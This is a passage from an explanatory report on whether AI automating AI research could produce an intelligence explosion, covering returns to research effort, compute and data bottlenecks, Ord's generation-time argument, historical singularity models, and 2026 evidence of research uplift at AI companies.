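Leaving out post-training lowers estimates of *r*. The usual estimates measure how efficiently a company can pretrain a model, but researchers also improve post-training and scaffolds, and those gains multiply with the gains from pretraining. If the same research effort doubles efficiency in pretraining and doubles it again in post-training, it has produced two doublings, but the usual estimates count only one. Forethought thinks counting such gains could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.

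It adds perhaps another factor of two for new abilities, which efficiency measures do not fully capture. Chan and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously, which is that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But Ho and Whitfill point out that the adjustment could instead lower *r*, because *A* might have grown much more slowly if it measured intelligence rather than efficiency.

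Forethought's best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4 with both upward adjustments, and about 0.5 to 2 after also allowing for fixed hardware. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute would make an explosion unlikely unless the omitted gains are large. The upward and downward adjustments are about the same size, and nobody has measured any of them directly, so the evidence puts *r* close to 1, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

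The model also may not fit at all. Erdil and colleagues tested whether Bloom's measure of research effort helps explain productivity growth in the United States. The link was so weak that chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 13 percent of the time. More research surely helps growth, but these data are only weak evidence of that and can't be used to estimate *r* precisely.

### Fading progress can still be fast

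Full automation would still matter if *r* were below 1. In Forethought's example with an *r* of 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Forethought compares very roughly with a year of progress in leading AI systems today, including the gains from more and better chips. The slowdown would become obvious only in later years.

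This case depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes. If it took six months instead of one, the same *r* would allow fewer than two doublings in the first year. The initial research speedup from the new workforce could therefore matter more in that year than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

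## Limits set by computing power, data and remaining human work

A company with millions of automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments, data to train models, and people to do any work that AI could not. Better software doesn't multiply these inputs the way it multiplies AI researchers. How much these inputs limit research depends on how well extra AI labour can substitute for them.

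### Work that stays at human speed

Amdahl's law gives the simplest limit. If a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the work as a whole gets done 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the overall speedup is 9.2 times. However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed ten times.

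Research reaches that limit only if the people whose work is automated move full-time to the work that remains. Take a laboratory of 1,000 people, 100 of whom do work that AI can't. If AI replaces the other 900 and they leave, research goes no faster, because the 100 are as busy as before. It goes ten times as fast only if the 900 can learn the remaining work and all 1,000 can divide it without slowing one another down. Some work, such as setting priorities for the whole laboratory, is hard to divide among that many people.

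A laboratory can also raise the limit by changing how it works. It could have AI run twenty extra checks on every result so that human reviewers need less time for each one. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is how far a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and Amdahl's limit of ten applies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks with an elasticity between zero and one, so plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. In a standard model of this kind, if only people can do a tenth of the tasks, the limit rises from ten to about 22 at an elasticity of 0.25 and to 100 at 0.5.

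The limit rises further as AI takes over more tasks. In the same model, each one percent improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is one, each doubling of the technology halves the human share, and Amdahl's limit goes from 10 to 20 to 40. The limit then grows as fast as a fully automated workforce would on a fixed stock of chips, so progress could accelerate while people still did some of the work. But if the last 2 percent of tasks could never be automated, the limit would stop at 50. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter.

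People still set research priorities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. More of today's AI labour doesn't always substitute for human work, even on a task with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Spending on people kept producing speedups for longer, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where it levelled off is unreliable.

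### Chips for experiments

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments a week, and its research staff grows a hundredfold. If labour and compute are substitutes, the new researchers can make up for the shortage of chips by choosing the ten experiments more carefully and learning more from each, but if the two inputs are complements, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips.

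The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one. The table shows how much research output grows when labour increases but compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | None |
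| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 32 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

At any value below one, compute would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but how soon depends heavily on the value. At 0.9, research might first become hundreds of times as productive, while at 0.5 the explosion would stop almost immediately.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so they could infer the elasticity from how strongly the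 companies shifted towards compute.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But this version of their model treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. In a second version, useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, so research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the theory doesn't allow negative values). An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

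The same history can make compute and research labour look like either substitutes or complements, depending on whether compute is measured in total or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company triples its compute per researcher. Its compute per researcher has risen by a larger factor than the relative price fell, so the two look like substitutes. Now suppose that frontier training runs also grew tenfold over the same years. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much as before, relative to wages, and the company runs 0.3 times as many per researcher. Relative to wages, it spends 1.5 times as much on experiments per researcher, despite their higher price. The company presumably can't replace experiments with more thinking, so the two look like complements.

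Whether software alone could produce an explosion depends on this difference. If computing power and research labor are substitutes, fully automated research on fixed chips accelerates under the usual condition that *r* is above 1. If they are complements, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Better training algorithms don't help when the two are complements. They let each experiment produce a better model, but they improve the frontier model just as much, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the chips can run stays the same.

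The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Later work suggests that a third is much too low. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter. It put total research and development compute at $5 billion, and used details such as the number of chips and the length of each run to estimate that final training runs accounted for 10 percent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found shares of 12.3 percent at Z.ai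 and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as to experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't by itself bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

These shares also imply that an automated laboratory couldn't run many more experiments by reassigning its chips. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. If it had stopped serving customers and cancelled every final training run, it could have spent about one and a half times as much on its other research. The automated researchers would also need some of those chips to run on.

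A more promising way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolations from very small scales already work, and that more research could improve them. If AI systems did that research, their labour would substitute for compute.

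*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some support for this. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each. Developers could have produced half of them on no more than eight H100 chips. The compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Experiments therefore seem to have grown, but more slowly than frontier training runs, a pattern that falls between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

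### Gains that appear only at large scale

Barnett's count treats all innovations alike, although a few may matter far more than the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements such as newer optimisers and activation functions from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. When they included published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total rose to about 76 times.

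In experiments with LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023 suggests that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360. The switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that gain when it is measured logarithmically.

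The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure. That paper fitted equations to existing models and found negligible changes in how performance scales with compute. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they trained the competing designs themselves, but small errors in their measured trends would become large when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute.

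If they are right, some of the measured progress in algorithms came from buying more chips. Their example is a series of ever larger Transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network at a time. Measured against LSTMs, these models become about 63 percent more efficient every year because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but measured against ordinary Transformers they show no progress, since they are always exactly twice as efficient. If a company stopped buying chips, the 63 percent annual gain would stop too, even though its researchers had not become less productive.

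Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute. An automated laboratory might then keep finding better algorithms without gaining capability, because it has too few chips to exploit them.

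An AI system limited to small experiments might not recognise useful changes that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such changes can look modest in a small experiment, and might even make a small model worse. This is a reason to take Whitfill and Wu's second version seriously, because the most valuable ideas would be the ones that need large tests.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies knew they would have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that made good use of it and had little reason to look for ones that work well on a fixed amount. University laboratories, which have few chips, already look for the second kind to some extent. An AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might do the same and find many of them. The historical record might therefore be misleading, but nobody has shown that these neglected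 algorithms exist. Also, a laboratory that stopped adding chips in 2026 would still be working at a very large scale, where past discoveries such as the Transformer helped most.

### Data and feedback

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data, which may be a large omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They expect better filtering of pretraining text to give a one-time boost, while the supply of post-training data could keep growing, partly because AI can help produce it.

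Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate good work to a model that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, companies get around limits on data by training models on problems whose answers a program can check. If a check takes one second, one machine can perform 86,400 a day. In biology, a model may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. If an experiment takes a week, one laboratory bench yields 52 results a year, some of them misleading. More AI labour can choose better experiments and analyse the results faster, but it can't speed up cell growth.

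Much of AI research falls on the favourable side of this divide. A shortage of data might therefore limit what recursive self-improvement produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could become far better at optimising code and proving theorems while its skill in messier work improved at an ordinary pace.

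### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the growth spurts they expect with a training process that has two necessary parts, whose costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

*A* is overall efficiency, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Suppose both parts start at 2, so that *A* is 1, and AI can improve only the second. The first doubling of *A*₂ takes four months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

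| Months elapsed | *A*₂ | Overall efficiency, *A* | Growth in *A* per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 8 | 1.60 | 9.5% |
| 7 | 16 | 1.78 | 11.1% |
| 7.5 | 32 | 1.88 | 12.1% |

Measured only by overall efficiency, progress accelerates for more than seven months. It stops soon afterward because the first part has not improved, so *A* can never exceed 2.

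Progress would speed up again if AI learned to improve the first part. With *A*₂ at 32, doubling *A*₁ from 2 to 4 would raise overall efficiency from 1.88 to 3.56. AI progress could thus come in spurts, separated by slow periods in which AI or people work out how to improve the next part. A short acceleration would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless it spread across many parts of the process.

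Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making inference faster, and smaller ones in designing network architectures. This could make the slow periods long, because in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, one change of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer, accounts for 72 percent of past gains on a logarithmic scale.

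### More chips and more money

Better AI can also enlarge the stock of chips, by improving hardware production or by earning money to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these feedback loops add to that of the software loop, and that progress accelerates if the total exceeds one. If the software loop had a strength of 0.8, progress would fade with a fixed stock of chips. Adding a revenue loop with a strength of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

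*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the combination in more detail. In its model, advances in one research sector, such as software or hardware, aid research in the others, and higher output pays for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI couldn't yet do didn't prevent this, provided that automation advanced fast enough.

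Forethought is also more confident in the physical loops than in software. It gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for greater chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because more chips directly relieve the shortage of compute that might stall software.

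The physical loops are much slower because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory with a constant share of that capacity would need almost two years to get ten times as much compute for experiments. This growth already supports today's rate of progress, so hardware would accelerate progress only if capacity grew even faster.

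Money for more computing power is already becoming hard to find. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year across the industry, and Epoch AI expects that speeding up chip production from that level of spending would take dramatic economic changes. Investors still pay for much of the AI companies' spending, so revenue from AI funds less of the growth in computing power than the companies' budgets suggest. Local opposition is another obstacle, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

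## How fast the process could run

The speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how long each round takes and how much it adds. Most mathematical models leave out the length of each round and treat improvement as continuous.

### Shapes of growth

Ord starts from an equation that many of these models share. With *p* as the exponent, it is

dA/dt = k · A^p

*A* is AI capability, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. Doubling the constant *k* makes everything happen twice as fast. The exponent *p*, which is the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use, sets the shape of the curve. In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, *p* is above 1 when *r* is above 1.

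In each row of this table, the first doubling takes one year.

| *p* | Shape | Tenth doubling takes | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fading (a straight line) | 512 years | Never |
| 0.5 | Fading | 23 years | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 year | Never |
| 1.1 | Finite-time singularity | 6.4 months | After 15 years |
| 2 | Finite-time singularity | 17 hours | After 2 years |

When *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, the point at which *A* becomes infinite. Progress is therefore ten times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the time remains. In Chan and colleagues' main example, *p* is 1.39. Progress reaches ten times today's pace after 17 months, and the singularity comes only two months later. The model must fail before that point, but it could still be roughly accurate for the first year.

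### Infinity in four years

In the example from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Each doubling of speed doubles the percentage growth rate, so *p* is 2. Ord traces the argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

The model worked out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) is slower and includes money. In it, human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years. Spending on AI computers gradually adds artificial colleagues, and the larger community cuts costs faster. If a year's spending, at the starting prices, buys as much computing capacity as the whole human community has, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth,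 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because falling prices soon make up for a small budget.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, and he most doubted their assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever. He still thought the community could very probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

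When Yudkowsky posted the four-year version to a mailing list, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was implausible as a scenario because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled the change from human to machine research in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. On his model, people watching the trend in computer speed would get little warning of the singularity. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, that people add knowledge at a steady rate, and that computers add it in proportion to their speed. If human work alone doubles computer speed every two years, then nearly nine years before the singularity, computers are only 5 percent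 faster than that trend would predict. They are about 55 percent faster three years before it, and about ten times as fast three and a half months before it.

Moravec thought his assumption was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that any *p* above 1 still produces a singularity, though perhaps a distant one. If the first doubling takes a year and *p* is 1.01, the singularity is 145 years away.

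The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a curve that accelerates forever without reaching infinity, like Ord's example of growth at a rate of *A* × log *A*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil (2005) found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He justified the logarithm by arguing that a network's value to each user grows in proportion to the logarithm of its size. He also derived a similar curve by assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially. Because that spending is an outside input, this version doesn't describe self-sustaining acceleration.

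### Ord's argument about generation time

AI systems improve in steps. A company has to finish a better model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one full cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, even if every cycle squares the capability of the one before. In the continuous equation, squaring would produce a singularity because the improvements feed back without delay.

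A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that they have a finite sum, as 1, ½, ¼, … do.
2. The gains add up without limit.

Both conditions must hold. Even if generation times shrink towards zero, their total can be infinite. If the cycles take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … years, the third and fourth together last more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. But if the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, at a little over 100 years.

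Ord uses this tiny difference to compare two extreme loops. In the first, every cycle multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, but the cycles shrink only as 1/*n*, so there is no singularity. The second has a singularity even though its *n*th cycle adds just 1/*n*, because its cycles shrink as 1/*n*^1.01.

Whether *A* becomes infinite in a finite time is a poor guide to how fast it grows. Suppose *A* starts at 1 in both loops and the first cycle takes a year. In the loop with enormous gains, *A* reaches 2,048 after 22 months and a 620-digit number three months later. In the loop with tiny gains, *A* is about 11 after ten years. It becomes infinite after about a century, but two days before that it is still below 1,000.

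So Ord's theorem is a strong argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against dangerously fast progress. This table shows the difference by applying the theorem to Chan and colleagues' example. It gives the total software improvement if *r* never falls and each cycle's gain depends on the AI available when the cycle began.

| Months elapsed | Continuous improvement | Three-month cycles | Six-month cycles |
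|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 | 1,900-fold | 18-fold | 9-fold |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 110-fold | 25-fold |
| 36 | – | 330,000-fold | 540-fold |

The cycles keep the rate of progress from becoming infinite and delay the laboratory by a year or two. Its progress would still be accelerating in the third year if nothing else had stopped it.

The theorem also limits what anyone can infer from early data. Ord points out that if monthly growth in AI capability rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and continued in that pattern, capability would rise about 300-fold in a year but never reach a singularity. The economists' equation would suggest one from the same early figures. A singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. An elasticity above one is some evidence for an explosion,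 but Ord also wants to know how quickly, and how far, generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report generation times.

### How long real cycles take

In Ord's examples of feedback loops, rewriting a scaffold can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips could take decades.

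Pretraining is the hardest case to judge because it matters so much and a run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would slow an automated laboratory. They say a company could avoid the wait by continuing to improve one model through post-training instead of starting again, or shorten it by training more efficiently. If training became ten times as efficient, a three-month run would reach the same capability in nine days.

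Shortening the next run would mean giving up some capability, since companies could use the same efficiency gain to train a better model. They could also split the gain between the two. Suppose each generation doubles training efficiency, and the company uses half of the gain, a factor of about 1.4, to shorten the next run. The runs would take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into just over ten months. Each model would still be better than the last, so in theory the need to retrain doesn't rule out even a singularity.

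In practice the runs would stop getting shorter. Ord expects each kind of cycle to have some minimum length, and Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Training, testing and installing a new model in a week would be extremely fast by today's standards. If each weekly model were 10 percent better than the last, capability would grow exponentially at a steady rate, rising 140-fold in a year.

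Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through four stages. It starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the time between generations towards machine timescales. Once cycles can't get any shorter, progress continues at a much faster exponential rate, and it finally flattens as the systems approach some ceiling. The growth rate rises only in the second stage, so a curve fitted to that stage would badly overestimate later progress.

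The pace could be dangerous without acceleration. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its old shape, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

### How many years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the probabilities of different outcomes by simulating software progress after AI has taken over all AI research, with computing power held fixed. It measures progress in years of AI progress at the recent rate, including gains from both chips and software, and equates each year with a tenfold increase in effective training compute. It attributes about half of that progress to software.

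They judge it about 60 percent likely that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely that more than ten would. Three quantities drive these results:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8 |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve before it reaches its limits | A factor of 10^6 to 10^16 |

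Progress in the first year depends heavily on the initial speedup. If software progress became eight times as fast and software had supplied half of all progress before, the first year would bring four years' worth even with no further acceleration. Passing ten years' worth would take either a 20-fold initial speedup or a strong feedback loop. The 60 percent figure is therefore mostly a judgement about how much a huge automated workforce could initially speed up research, and nobody has observed anything like that.

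The room left for improvement matters more for the extreme outcomes. If software can improve only a millionfold, the explosion ends after six years' worth of progress, however strong the feedback is. Davidson and Houlden estimated the limit partly by comparing AI training with human learning. They then asked various people how far efficiency could exceed the brain's, and had others review the answers. Replying to a reader, Davidson accepted that the uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

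The process may also stop earlier, at one of several ceilings that Ord lists below the ultimate limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip much worse than physics allows. Training data may lack information that people have never written down. The first automated researchers may have weaknesses that stall the process early. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Chan and colleagues observe that economists have checked the growth model behind all these estimates only against growth of a few percent a year, which adds further uncertainty.

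### More workers or better minds

Most of these models measure efficiency, so they describe growth in the number of AI researchers more than growth in their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because an automated laboratory could also work on making its researchers more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two.

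That holds only if greater intelligence is achievable. Ord himself doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at everything, because performance may level off where no program can check the answers. Efficiency could then rise enormously while AI remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If the share of working hours in which an AI makes a mistake falls from 4 percent to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, the average time between mistakes rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, although the AI has only become reliable at one kind of work. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer tasks METR sets, but the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

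## Evidence from inside AI companies

Most estimates of how fast AI could improve itself depend on how much AI speeds up research. AI companies are the best places to measure this, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own work. The easiest quantities to count, such as lines of code, are the least informative about the pace of research.

### Code volume

Until Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic put the share above 80 percent in May 2026 and, in a securities filing that October, above 90 percent for September.

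Each engineer also merges far more code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The daily count was about 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The October filing reported more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter.

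If both figures count code the same way, engineers contributed over five times as much code per day in the third quarter as in the second. Nothing else Anthropic has published suggests that its research became five times as productive over the same period.

Anthropic warns that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of output, not its quality. Models also write longer code than people. Ten developers in a METR experiment from early 2025 wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.6.

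Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have given to a person. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of output exaggerates their value, because Anthropic would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on them.

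The same surge is happening outside AI research. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on pace for 14 billion a year. Programmers' productivity is unlikely to have grown as much.

### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that an eightfold rise in code nevertheless implies a large gain in research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only that half. In the simplest economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, their output is

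research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code then produces √8, or about 2.8 times, as much research.

The answer may not depend much on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes badly, extra code soon loses its value. But researchers would then also spend less time coding, so they could only have produced eight times as much code if AI had made coding extremely fast, and the time they saved would go into other research. This table applies Kwa's formulas to three values of the elasticity of substitution.

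| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup on coding | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The uplift hardly changes. It is much more sensitive to the assumptions that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks much of the remaining code may be nearly worthless, which could leave only 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

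AI speeds up research by less than it speeds up researchers, because experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a formula in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, a 2.8-fold uplift in labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires a 3.5-fold uplift.

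### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer a month earlier, for Claude Opus 4.6, was twice as much. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by autumn, informal reports from staff put the increase at about twelvefold.

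Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat less than fourfold. Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated it at about 1.6-fold, which would speed up overall AI progress by about 20 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers found uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about speed and value separately, because people often do more of a task when AI makes it quick. For example, someone might use AI to build a chart tool in ten minutes instead of a day, which is a huge speedup, but the tool may be worth only ten minutes of work.

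In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure AI's effect on developers' speed without relying on their own estimates. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but their tasks took 19 percent longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same proportion, their fourfold uplift would really be 2.8-fold, but nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk with better tools and more practice.

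METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. The raw results showed some evidence of a speedup. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

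In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had also relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

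METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research in key fields. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. That possibility matters for any forecast of recursive self-improvement.

A later survey of 18 Anthropic researchers was also too small to settle much. One respondent thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Todd notes that Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

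### Work that companies hand over

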